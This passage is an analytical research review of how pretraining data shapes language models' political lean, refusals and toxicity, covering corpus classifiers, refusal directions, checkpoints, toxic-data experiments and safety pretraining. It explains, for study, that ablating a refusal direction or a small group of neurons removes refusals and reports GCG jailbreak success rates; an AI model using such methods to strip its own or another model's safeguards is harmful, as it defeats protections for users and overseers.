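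### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples from each corpus, including 200,000 documents each from RefinedWeb and the Pile. They used a language model to label each sampled document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, counting non-political documents as neutral. Samples this large vary little by chance. In two samples of Olmo 2's main corpus, the left-leaning shares were 4.1% and 4.3%.

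The pretraining corpora contained 1.66 to 2.55 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones, and Olmo 3's fine-tuning data contained 4.5 to 6.3 times as many. Political text is scarce in both. In the Pile, the classifier labelled 3.9% of documents as left-leaning and 1.5% as right-leaning.

Classifier errors are a bigger concern than sampling. The first version of the study tested its classifier, Llama 3.1 70B, on 900 news articles that experts had labelled. The classifier correctly labelled 66% of the left-leaning articles and the same share of the right-leaning ones, and seldom confused the two. But it labelled 14.1% of neutral articles as left-leaning and only 5.5% as right-leaning, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1. Since about 95% of a pretraining corpus is neutral, these errors alone could produce a left-to-right ratio like the ones Ceron and colleagues found in such corpora.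 The classifier must err much less often on ordinary web pages than on news, because it labelled only 3.9% of the Pile as left-leaning, but its errors may be just as lopsided. *LLMs Left, right, and center* (2024) found a similar tendency in GPT-4, which placed news sites slightly further left than a human rating service did.

Ceron and colleagues also checked the lean without the classifier, by counting documents from news outlets whose political lean human annotators had judged. They adjusted for the larger number of left-leaning outlets on their list. Left-leaning outlets supplied 62% of these documents in RefinedWeb and between 59% and 65% in Olmo 2's two corpora. The leftward lean therefore seems real, although by this measure the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is below 2 to 1.

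Developers can produce such a lean without intending to. In Olmo 2's main corpus, right-leaning documents came more often from blogs, and left-leaning ones more often from established newspapers such as *The Guardian*. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents was 2.8 in the main corpus and 3.1 in the midtraining corpus, which was filtered more strictly for quality. A filter that selects newspapers over blogs would raise this ratio even if its designers never considered politics.

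A different problem with the fine-tuning figures is that some of what Ceron and colleagues count as political text may consist of refusals. They grouped the political documents by topic, and two of the groups in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful", "respectful" and "assistant". These look like safety examples, in which a user asks for something offensive and the assistant objects.

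### Scoring corpora and models on eight issues

To compare documents with models, Ceron and colleagues scored both on eight policy issues. A second classifier decided whether each political document supported or opposed each issue. They tested two candidates for this classifier, Qwen3.6-27B and GPT-5.4-mini, on 200 hand-labelled documents. Average precision, the share of labels that were correct, was 0.77 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.78 for GPT-5.4-mini. Average recall, the share of true cases found, was 0.88 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. Both did worst on law and order, with a precision of 0.69.

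A corpus's stance score on an issue is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. RefinedWeb's sample had 658 documents in favour of a larger welfare state and 310 against, which gives a score of 0.36. The table shows the scores calculated from the study's counts for two of the corpora.

| Issue | RefinedWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded environmental protection | 0.59 | 0.54 |
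| Liberal society | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Expanded welfare state | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Restrictive migration policy | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| Law and order | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Restrictive financial policy | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Liberal economic policy | −0.49 | −0.47 |

To test the models, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024), which were collected from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for at least three days a week. Each statement comes in six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and a version with the opposite meaning. They combined these with 12 ways of asking for an opinion, which makes 72 wordings, and sampled 30 answers to each, so every model gave up to 2,160 answers per statement. The negated and opposite versions partly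 guard against a common weakness of political questionnaires, because a model that agrees with everything contradicts itself on them. If agreement with those two versions counts as disagreement with the original, such a model scores (4 − 2)/6, or about 0.33, instead of 1.

A model's stance on a statement is (A − D)/(A + D), where A is the number of answers that agree and D is the number that disagree. The score for a whole issue gives more weight to statements on which the model is consistent. If an issue has two statements that favour it, and a model scores 0.9 on one and −0.1 on the other, the plain average is 0.4, but the weighted score is (0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8.

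The documents and the statements are not always about the same subjects. In the first version of the study, the statements on open foreign policy were mostly about the European Union, while the documents discussed topics such as the war in Ukraine and detention at Guantanamo.

### How much a correlation of 0.88 can show

Ceron and colleagues then compared each model's eight scores with those of its training data. The correlation averaged 0.88 across seven pairs of model and dataset, where 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation was also 0.88 for Falcon 2 and RefinedWeb, and 0.66 for Pythia and the Pile.

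Each correlation rests on only eight points. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts r to a scale on which the error is roughly normal:

- z = ½ ln((1 + 0.88)/(1 − 0.88)) = 1.376
- The standard error is 1/√(8 − 3) = 0.447.
- The 95% interval for z is 1.376 ± 1.96 × 0.447, or 0.499 to 2.252.
- Converted back to correlations, this is 0.46 to 0.98.

Falcon's true correlation could therefore be moderate or nearly perfect. The same calculation for Pythia gives a range of −0.08 to 0.93, so its result is compatible with no relationship. Averaging seven pairs doesn't make the estimate much more certain, because five of the pairs involve versions of Olmo 3 and all seven use the same issues.

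Fisher's method also assumes that the eight points are independent, but political opinions are correlated. Someone who wants a larger welfare state is more likely to want stronger environmental protection too. Under the study's coding, support counts as left-wing on four issues and as right-wing on the other four, and both corpora in the table lean left on all eight. A model with an equally strong left-wing stance on every issue would have scores that correlate with RefinedWeb's at 0.91, slightly higher than Falcon's do, even though its scores would contain no information about any corpus beyond the general lean. The result is therefore good evidence that the models and their corpora lean the same way, but much weaker evidence that a model's stance on each issue follows its training text about that issue.

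Even a perfect correlation could have a cause other than political text. In an experiment described in Communications of the ACM, Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained reward models, which score other models' answers, on collections of factual statements. They removed the explicitly political statements first, but the reward models still preferred left-leaning views. Scientific and factual text may therefore contribute to the lean, and a corpus with many newspapers and academic papers will probably contain more of it, as well as more political text.

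*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found a similar match on 32 US Supreme Court cases, where models' views were closer to those in their training data than to public opinion in surveys, but this is also a correlation. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues provide stronger evidence that text can cause a political change. They fine-tuned the same models on 52,304 matched articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI produces with its Grok model. With Grokipedia, Qwen3-8B went from accepting left-leaning users' arguments more often, by 13.1 percentage points, to accepting right-leaning users' arguments more often, by 1.2 points. In Qwen3-32B, the gap fell from 8.6 points to 0.1. But the experiment measured how readily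 a model accepts a user's argument, which can change without the model's own stance changing.

### Explaining a shared lean and explaining a difference

The political content of RefinedWeb and the Pile is almost the same. Their scores differ by less than 0.06 on every issue, and the correlation between them is 0.997. Falcon's scores must therefore correlate with the Pile's at between 0.84 and 0.91, even though Falcon was not trained on the Pile. Someone with only the scores could not tell which model was trained on which corpus.

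This similarity helps to explain why models from different developers lean the same way. If every large English corpus leans left to a similar degree, models trained on any of them may well do the same. But the lean of the corpora can hardly explain why two models differ. Training Falcon on the Pile instead would have exposed it to much the same mix of political views, so by the swap test this feature of the data accounts for little of any gap between Falcon and Pythia. The gap between their correlations, 0.88 and 0.66, could easily be chance, or it could arise because Pythia, which was trained on far less text, answers less consistently.

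Olmo 3's pretraining corpora differ a little more from the other two, with correlations between 0.93 and 0.96. Some of these differences are statistically significant, but three model families are too few to tell whether they matter. A useful comparison would need several corpora with clearly different political leanings, and models that are otherwise alike. Other influences may well be larger. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models tended to lean further left, and that English prompts drew more left-leaning answers than prompts in Turkish, Slovenian or Romanian.

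Eight broad scores also leave out most of what a corpus contains. Two corpora could have similar scores on welfare and migration even if one had thousands of pages about a particular protest and the other had none. Such differences could matter because the refusals that Pan and Xu recorded concerned particular people and events.

### Before and after post-training

The base models took weak stances, largely because their answers contradicted each other when the wording changed. They mostly took the same sides as the post-trained versions of Olmo, which answered more consistently. Ceron and colleagues conclude that pretraining probably plays the main part, and note that the fine-tuning data contains little political text. The small amount of political text is not very strong evidence for this, since Kim and Kim substantially changed a model's refusals by rewording only 256 replies.

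Questionnaires also work badly on base models. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) avoided them by measuring the probability each model assigned to texts from different parties. Nationalist and far-right texts were less probable than social-democratic ones, and the results for base models and their post-trained versions correlated at 0.99. This correlation supports the view that the difference originates in pretraining. However, the method measures how well a model predicts a party's language, which can be high even if the model's output doesn't favor the party's positions.

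Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached the opposite conclusion about international disputes. They asked seven pairs of base and chat models which of two countries had acted more justifiably. Six of the base models were close to neutral. After post-training, six of the seven families shifted in the direction their developer's location would suggest. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, went from neutral on China to favouring it by odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may have had preferences the test didn't reveal.

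The two conclusions may both be right, because a developer has more reason to write example answers about its own country's disputes than about childcare in Europe. The testing method may also matter. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied non-political preferences in Olmo 3, such as which butterfly it names when asked for a random one. Preferences that survived rewording affected 9.8% of questions after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of post-training, while preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. If political preferences behave the same way, a test that averages over 72 wordings will mostly detect those that come from pretraining.

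### Stance and willingness to answer

The stance score ignores every reply that neither agrees nor disagrees. A model that agrees 1,944 times and disagrees 216 times scores 0.8. A model that agrees 90 times, disagrees 10 times and refuses 2,060 times also scores 0.8, although it refused more than 95% of the requests. The instructions also make refusals less likely, because Ceron, Falk and colleagues chose the ones that drew the most valid answers in a pilot test.

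Bladon and Bent separately measured each model's willingness to take a side, as the probability that its reply would begin with one of the two permitted answers. For the chat version of Mistral 7B, a French model, that probability was 9% in English and 60% in French. The same model's willingness can therefore differ greatly between languages, and Mistral's stance in English reflects only a small fraction of its likely replies.

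Forcing a model to choose can also produce a stance that users would rarely see. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that a post-trained model gave balanced replies to all 84 of its open-ended political prompts, and argues that the left lean in earlier studies may partly come from tests that rule out balance. A corpus full of left-leaning articles might make a model favour a larger welfare state when it has to choose, but whether it chooses at all may depend more on examples of assistants declining to give an opinion, which Ceron and colleagues did not count.

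## Base models that refuse before any safety training

In 2024, researchers commonly assumed that refusal came only from post-training. Kissane and colleagues tested this assumption that year on three base models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's LLaMA 1 7B. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites this work and extends it to newer models.

Kissane and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set. The base models refused 48% of them on average, and their chat versions refused 90%.

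The 48% counts only responses that opened with phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI", so it misses refusals worded differently. The researchers also made the models choose the most probable token at every step. If a refusal is the most likely opening, even with a probability of only 30%, a model tested this way refuses every time, while a model that picked tokens at random according to their probabilities would refuse about 30% of the time.

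### Prompting a base model as an assistant

A base model only continues text, so researchers give it the start of a transcript, with the request after the label "User:" and then the label "Assistant:" for the model to continue from. The model predicts what an assistant would have written next, so a refusal is a prediction about how that character would respond. If the transcript labeled the second speaker a henchman instead, a model that predicts text well should refuse less often.

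The models needed different prompt formats. The Qwen base model worked with the special formatting used for its chat version, but Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense until the researchers switched to plain labels. Yu and colleagues had similar trouble with the base version of Mistral 7B and used the instruction-tuned version instead, so their Mistral figures are not evidence about base models.

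In follow-up testing, how often Pythia 12B refused harmful requests depended heavily on the prompt's wording. It refused 13% of them when the prompt used plain labels. In a second test, it refused every request when the prompt began with the introduction normally given to Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1. That introduction describes a chat between a curious user and an AI assistant who gives helpful, detailed and polite answers, and it doesn't mention harm or refusal.

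Pythia's weights and training data were the same in both tests, so the whole 87-point gap came from the prompt. Kissane and colleagues left this introduction out of their LLaMA 1 test because it might influence the result, and they warn against drawing strong conclusions from the exact rates. Two base models may differ under one prompt but not under another, so comparing them under a single prompt is weak evidence about their training data.

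### Where the refusals could come from

There are at least four plausible sources.

- Chatbot transcripts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon pasted its replies across the web. A later corpus can contain many requests followed by a chatbot's refusal.
- Machine-written text and instruction data. For Qwen2, Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to filter and write pretraining text, and added instruction data. Less is known about Qwen 1.5, but its ease with the chat format suggests that it had seen similar examples.
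- Safety filtering. Google filtered Gemma 2's corpus to reduce unsafe content. If a filter deletes pages where someone answers a harmful question, refusals make up a larger share of the replies that remain, even though nobody has added any.
- Ordinary human text. People refuse to help each other with crimes, and forum users often write that they are sorry but don't know how to do something.

LLaMA 1 is the most useful of the three models for separating these explanations. Its web text came from Common Crawl collections dated 2017 to 2020, according to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), so it cannot have included ChatGPT's replies. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, also dates from 2020. Qi and colleagues had separately found refusals in the base version of Llama 2, whose pretraining data ended in September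 2022.

A base model can therefore refuse without being trained on chatbot transcripts. LLaMA 1 and Pythia most likely learned to refuse from ordinary human text, because their developers did not add chatbot-written examples either.

Chatbot transcripts may still have affected the newer models. Many refusals from the Qwen and Gemma base models read like a chatbot's, while those from LLaMA 1 were short and blunt. Similar refusal rates can have different causes, and LLaMA 1 also differs from the other two in general ability. A cleaner test would train two otherwise identical models, one on web pages from before ChatGPT and one on the same pages plus later transcripts. Kissane and colleagues did not have such a pair. Developers can change a model's behaviour by designing its pretraining text to do so. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), attacks succeeded 11% of the time against a base model trained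 this way and 44% of the time against a standard one.

### "I won't" and "I can't"

"I cannot" can express either unwillingness or inability. Many of the refusals from LLaMA 1 and Pythia expressed inability, with the model replying that it did not understand the request or could not carry it out. Kissane and colleagues call these "incompetent refusals". A search for "I cannot" counts both kinds, so the share of requests that LLaMA 1 declined because they were harmful may be well below half.

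A model that has merely learned to claim ignorance should do so for harmless requests too. Yu and colleagues tested two newer base models on both harmful and harmless requests. Llama 3 8B refused 55% of 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, but only 2 of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 61% of the harmful requests and 13 of the harmless ones.

These two models clearly treat harmful requests differently from other requests. This is good evidence that their refusals aren't just a general habit of claiming not to know, although harmful requests may also ask for rarer knowledge. Both models learned from corpora collected at least partly after ChatGPT's release, so the difference doesn't show that ordinary human text taught them to refuse.

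### What a refusal direction is

Researchers can also look for a shared cause inside a base model and its chat version. While a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. At each layer of Olmo 3 7B the list has 4,096 numbers. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that they could control refusal in chat models through a single direction in this space. They averaged the activations for a set of harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first:

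r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This difference, r, is the refusal direction. Adding a multiple of r to the activations makes a model refuse more. Removing the part of the activations that lies along r, which researchers call ablation, can stop it refusing. If r̂ is r scaled to a length of 1, ablation replaces the activations x with

x′ = x − (x · r̂)r̂

If x had only two numbers instead of thousands, say (3, 4), and r̂ were (1, 0), ablation would set the first number to zero and leave the second unchanged, so x′ would be (0, 4).

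Kissane and colleagues calculated a direction from 32 pairs of instructions for each base model and another for its chat version. When they added either direction to the base model's activations, it refused more than 88% of harmful requests. They could also make it refuse harmless requests. When they ablated the direction in the Qwen and Gemma base models, refusals almost disappeared.

Ablation is the stronger evidence here because removing a direction can stop refusals only if the model was relying on it. Pushing hard along a direction associated with the word "sorry", by contrast, might produce a refusal that the model would never otherwise have written. Kissane and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthened a mechanism the Qwen and Gemma base models already had. However, both models' training data may have contained chatbot text or filtered replies, so this mechanism could have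 come from another chatbot's fine-tuning data.

#### Why LLaMA 1 is less clear

Adding a refusal direction also made LLaMA 1 refuse more, but the direction calculated from LLaMA 1 itself often produced replies that claimed to be unable to comply. Removing a direction did not stop LLaMA 1's refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) distinguishes backward transfer, in which a chat model's direction works on its base model, from forward transfer, in which the base model's direction works on the chat model. Forward transfer failed for removal here too. Vicuna stopped refusing when researchers removed its own direction, but not when they removed LLaMA 1's.

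The difference between "I won't" and "I can't" may explain this. Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal in three chat models. After they ablated the direction for safety refusals, the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. If LLaMA 1's refusals are mostly claims of inability, a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests would miss much of what causes them.

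This explanation is untested on LLaMA 1. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* points out that developers teach the two kinds of refusal with different data and at different stages, so post-training could also have produced the separate directions. The messy result may also be due to LLaMA 1's weaker general ability.

### Following refusal through published checkpoints

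A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. When a developer publishes checkpoints from every stage, researchers can see when refusals appear. Several 2026 studies used the Olmo models' checkpoints this way, and their results only partly agree with the older finding.

Labunets (2026) reports in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that the base model of the small Olmo 2 1B refused few of 60 harmful prompts, while the model from every later training stage refused nearly all of them.

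*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B on 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, two collections of harmful requests. The table shows how often the model's final answer gave substantive help. "Think" is the version of Olmo 3 that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
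|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, the first step of post-training. Preference training then made both versions somewhat more willing to help with harmful requests, and after reinforcement learning both were still more willing than Instruct had been after supervised fine-tuning.

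The base model failed to help with 61% of the SORRY-Bench requests, but this is not a refusal rate. The judge counted any reply without substantive harmful content as safe, including the rambling or irrelevant text that base models often produce. Latif and colleagues gave the base model plain text to continue and the later checkpoints a chat format, so part of the drop in harmful replies from 39.0% to 3.0% may come from the change in prompt format. A fairer comparison would use both formats at every stage and count refusals, harmful answers and nonsense separately.

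Five other checkpoints went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without supervised fine-tuning. Their rates of harmful help on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the one trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks. Rewards alone can apparently raise or lower this rate substantially, although the low figure might again reflect some empty or irrelevant replies.

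#### Does the mechanism carry over in Olmo 3?

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared the refusal direction of Olmo 3 7B Instruct with the corresponding direction in its base model. The cosine between them was 0.155, where 1 means the directions are identical and 0 means they are at right angles. Only 2.4% of the squared length of one direction therefore lies along the other (0.155² ≈ 0.024).

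The overlap is still more than chance would explain, because 95% of random directions with a similar spread fell below 0.070. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the base model had a weak precursor and that post-training built most of the refusal mechanism. The model's representation of moral content, by contrast, formed during pretraining, and fine-tuning only rotated it, to a cosine of 0.757 with its earlier form. Olmo 3 seems to have learned to recognise moral content from its pretraining corpus, but to have learned most of how it refuses during post-training.

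Reblitz-Richardson read the direction at a formatting token just before the assistant's reply. A base model is less likely to have learned to connect that token with a decision to answer, so the cosine might understate what carried over. The overlap stayed flat, between 0.139 and 0.155, across 13 checkpoints from late in pretraining. All 13 came after midtraining, when the Olmo developers had already mixed in example answers, so we cannot tell from them whether the web text or those examples produced the precursor.

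The Olmo 3 result is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training always strengthens an existing mechanism. It doesn't directly contradict the Qwen and Gemma results, because Kissane and colleagues tested whether changing a direction changed behaviour, while the cosine measures only how similar two directions are. A direction with a small overlap might still somewhat affect the base model.

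#### Small groups of neurons

Yu and colleagues looked for the mechanism at the finer scale of neurons, the model's individual computing units. In each base model, they found a small group, fewer than 1% of the neurons they searched, that was important for refusal. Removing this group cut the refusal rate on HarmBench requests from 55% to zero in Llama 3 and from 61% to 0.6% in Qwen 2.5.

Removing the same number of random neurons also reduced refusals, to 38% in Llama 3 and 23% in Qwen 2.5. General damage to the model could therefore account for more than half of the drop in Qwen, which makes the Llama result more convincing.

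They then fine-tuned Llama 3 on refusals and searched again at successive checkpoints. Each search started from the group of neurons found at the previous checkpoint, which made it more likely to find a similar group. This could explain some of the overlap between neighbouring groups, which fell gradually from 98% to 78%, as if an old mechanism were slowly changing. Independent searches of a single checkpoint found groups that overlapped by only 26% on average, so the model evidently has several groups of neurons that can produce refusals. Finding a similar group before and after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that post-training relied on it.

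The newer work therefore confirms that some base models refuse harmful requests, with rates for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 close to the older average. It does not show that every base model does so, or that post-training only amplifies an existing tendency. It also covers openly harmful requests, not the political questions on which Chinese and American models differ most. Researchers could ask the base versions of both groups of models those questions. Even a clear difference would need careful interpretation, because a base model that declines to discuss Taiwan may have learned to do so from official web pages, from text by people who avoid the subject, or from chatbot refusals in the web data used to train it.

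## Removing or adding toxic text in pretraining

Before pretraining, most developers delete some of the hateful, abusive or obscene text that researchers call toxic. Models imitate their training text, so a model trained on fewer insults should produce fewer. Several research groups have tested this by training small models on text with less or more toxic content, and deletion alone did not always help.

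### What harm filters remove

For Command A, Cohere first dropped websites known for sexual content or child sexual abuse material, then used a classifier to remove low-quality pages, including more sexual content. Cohere still allows businesses to choose whether the finished model can write sexual content, using one of two safety modes set in the system prompt. The "contextual" mode permits it, while the "strict" mode stops the model from discussing the subject at all. Both modes use the same weights and the same filtered corpus, so the filter can't explain why one refuses and the other doesn't. Cohere sets the balance between refusing and answering in post-training, where it combines refusals with harmless requests that use similar words.

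Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models. Developers described blocklists of websites, lists of forbidden words, classifiers that recognise toxic text, and quality filters that keep pages resembling a trusted source such as Wikipedia. Newer reports tend to describe filters only in general terms, and most developers do not release the code, so outsiders can seldom check whether a filter caused a difference between two models.

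Stranisci and Hardmeier then ran seven filters on samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed, grouped by the person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" here covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. The table shows the five filters that target harmful text. The first is the word list used to build C4, a widely used cleaned version of Common Crawl.

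| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API classifier | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

Four of the five filters removed women more often than men of the same origin, and the fifth, Perspective API, removed both at nearly the same rate. Some of the removals were probably intended, since the most commonly removed Western women were pornographic actors. Others look like mistakes. The HateBase terms that matched most often included "slave" and "blacks", which appear in many history books, and "married to", which appears in almost any biography.

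The filters also often flagged different sentences as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Quality filters removed far more text but were poor at finding toxicity. One that favoured pages like those popular on Reddit deleted 45% of sentences but kept 69% of those that other filters flagged.

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted all removals together, so the table doesn't show how much of the deleted text was harmless, and they did not train any models. A corpus that has lost 4% of its mentions of Western women still has plenty left, and it seems unlikely that a model trained on it would refuse to discuss women. The risk is greater for small groups whose names are on a word list. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite Dodge and colleagues, who found that filtering C4 coincided with a loss of terms for vulnerable groups.

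### Adding 4chan to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tried adding toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo 1B, a small model, on the same amount of clean text, about 20 billion tokens of C4, and added varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts' share of the training data ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. The researchers trained each version twice with different random starting points.

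They then gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two collections, ToxiGen and Real Toxicity Prompts. Many of the prompts are passages likely to lead to a hateful or obscene continuation. Perspective API scored each of the models' continuations from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

Li, Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the models by prompting them to be respectful, by supervised fine-tuning or preference training, and by steering, which changes a model's activations as it writes. To steer the models, they found the 30 attention heads (components that combine information from different tokens) that best distinguished toxic from harmless text, and pushed those heads' activations away from toxicity.

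Steering can damage a model's general ability, so the table also gives the loss on ordinary web text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. A loss of 2.60 is equivalent to choosing among about 13 equally likely tokens (e^2.60 ≈ 13.5), and a loss of 3.23 to choosing among about 25.

| Correction | Clean data: ToxiGen | Clean data: Real Toxicity | Clean data: loss | 10% toxic: ToxiGen | 10% toxic: Real Toxicity | 10% toxic: loss |
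|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

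Without correction, the model trained with 4chan data produced more toxic text than the clean model. After every correction, it produced less toxic text than the clean model did with the same correction. With steering, toxicity was lowest at 10% 4chan data and rose at higher percentages, but stayed below the clean model's.

The steering results overstate the benefit of training on 4chan, because medium and strong steering damaged the model trained on it more than the clean model. It is fairer to compare the two at similar losses, such as 2.85 for the 4chan model with medium steering and 2.88 for the clean model with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 against 13.3). Preference training gives more convincing evidence, because the losses were almost equal and the 4chan model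 was less toxic on both tests. With supervised fine-tuning, its advantage was only about two points.

The experiment doesn't show which feature of 4chan helped. Its posts are abusive, but they are also short, informal and argumentative, and C4 probably contains less writing of that kind. Training another set of models on an equally informal but polite forum would have shown whether the abuse itself mattered.

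None of these scores is a refusal rate, because a model can score low by continuing a hateful passage with something bland. The closest test to refusal used 200 harmful requests with a GCG attack, which adds a string of characters optimised by a program to make the model comply. Without steering, the attack worked 80% of the time on the clean model and 82% on the one trained with 10% toxic data. With strong steering, it worked 46% and 38.5% of the time, respectively. With only 200 requests, that 7.5-point gap could easily be chance.

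### Why more toxic text might make toxicity easier to suppress

Li, Chen and colleagues base their explanation on a theory called superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions in its activations, so some concepts must share directions. If a concept is rare in the training text, the model may represent it along nearly the same direction as something unrelated. They call this entanglement and define it for concept i as

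E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, taken over every other concept j,

where v_i and v_j are the concepts' directions, scaled to a length of 1. Suppose the direction for toxicity has an overlap of 0.9 with the direction for disagreement. Pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity would also push them 9 units away from disagreement, and the model might struggle to describe an argument. With an overlap of 0.2, the side effect would be only 2 units.

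Li, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a toy model with 4 dimensions and 12 artificial patterns to learn. Even with the best possible arrangement, the average entanglement could not fall below √((12 − 4)/(11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43. In practice, it was about 0.8 for the common patterns. Rare patterns were more entangled, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added more examples of them.

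The evidence for the Olmo models is less direct. Li, Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect toxicity from each attention head's activations. Average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one. The 4chan model also had more heads with especially high accuracy, which may matter more because steering uses only the best 30.

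Accuracy and entanglement are different measures, and the researchers measured entanglement only in the toy model. At the medium and strong settings, steering did more damage to the model trained on 4chan than to the other model, whereas we might expect less damage if lower entanglement were the whole explanation. This doesn't refute the theory, because the same setting may push the two models by different distances, but the mechanism is still a hypothesis for real language models.

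Suppressing toxic text during training can also make a model less toxic. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) uses influence functions to find the text that makes a model toxic, and reduces that text's effect as the model learns. The resulting models wrote much less toxic text and were more robust. The two findings are compatible, since a model may write few insults because it never learned to, or because it learned to recognise them and a later correction suppressed them.

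### Rewriting harmful pages instead of deleting them

A developer can also keep the subject of a harmful page and change how the page treats it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues did this in *Safety Pretraining*, where they trained a model called SafeLM with 1.7 billion parameters (weights). They prepared its corpus in several steps:

- Scoring. Two classifiers rated web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 for harmfulness, and the higher rating counted.
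- Rewriting. For pages that scored 1 to 3, Llama 3.1 8B wrote new versions that kept the facts and explained the harm. A page with a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
- Refusals. Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and the other speaker declines and gives a reason.
- Moral education. The researchers also had the dialogues turned into articles, so that the lesson did not appear only in conversations.
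- Warning labels. They inserted a marker for potentially unsafe content at random places in harmful text, at 5% of the positions.

The labels have little effect on their own. They are used in SafeBeam, a different way of generating text that keeps several possible continuations at once. At each step, SafeBeam discards the half to which the model assigns the highest probability of leading to a warning label.

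The scores were not always accurate. One classifier the researchers tried gave an article about motorised sunglasses 4 out of 5, with the explanation "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure". They chose other classifiers for the final corpus, but these also scored some harmless pages too high. These errors may matter less when pages are rewritten rather than deleted, because rewriting should preserve most of the information.

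To compare the steps, Maini, Goyal and colleagues trained models on successively larger combinations of data and gave them all the same post-training, including safety examples. Afterwards, every model complied with almost no direct harmful requests. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems and tested it again.

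| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% | |
| Only pages that scored 0 | 43.8% | +5.0 points |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% | −10.2 points |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% | −8.5 points |
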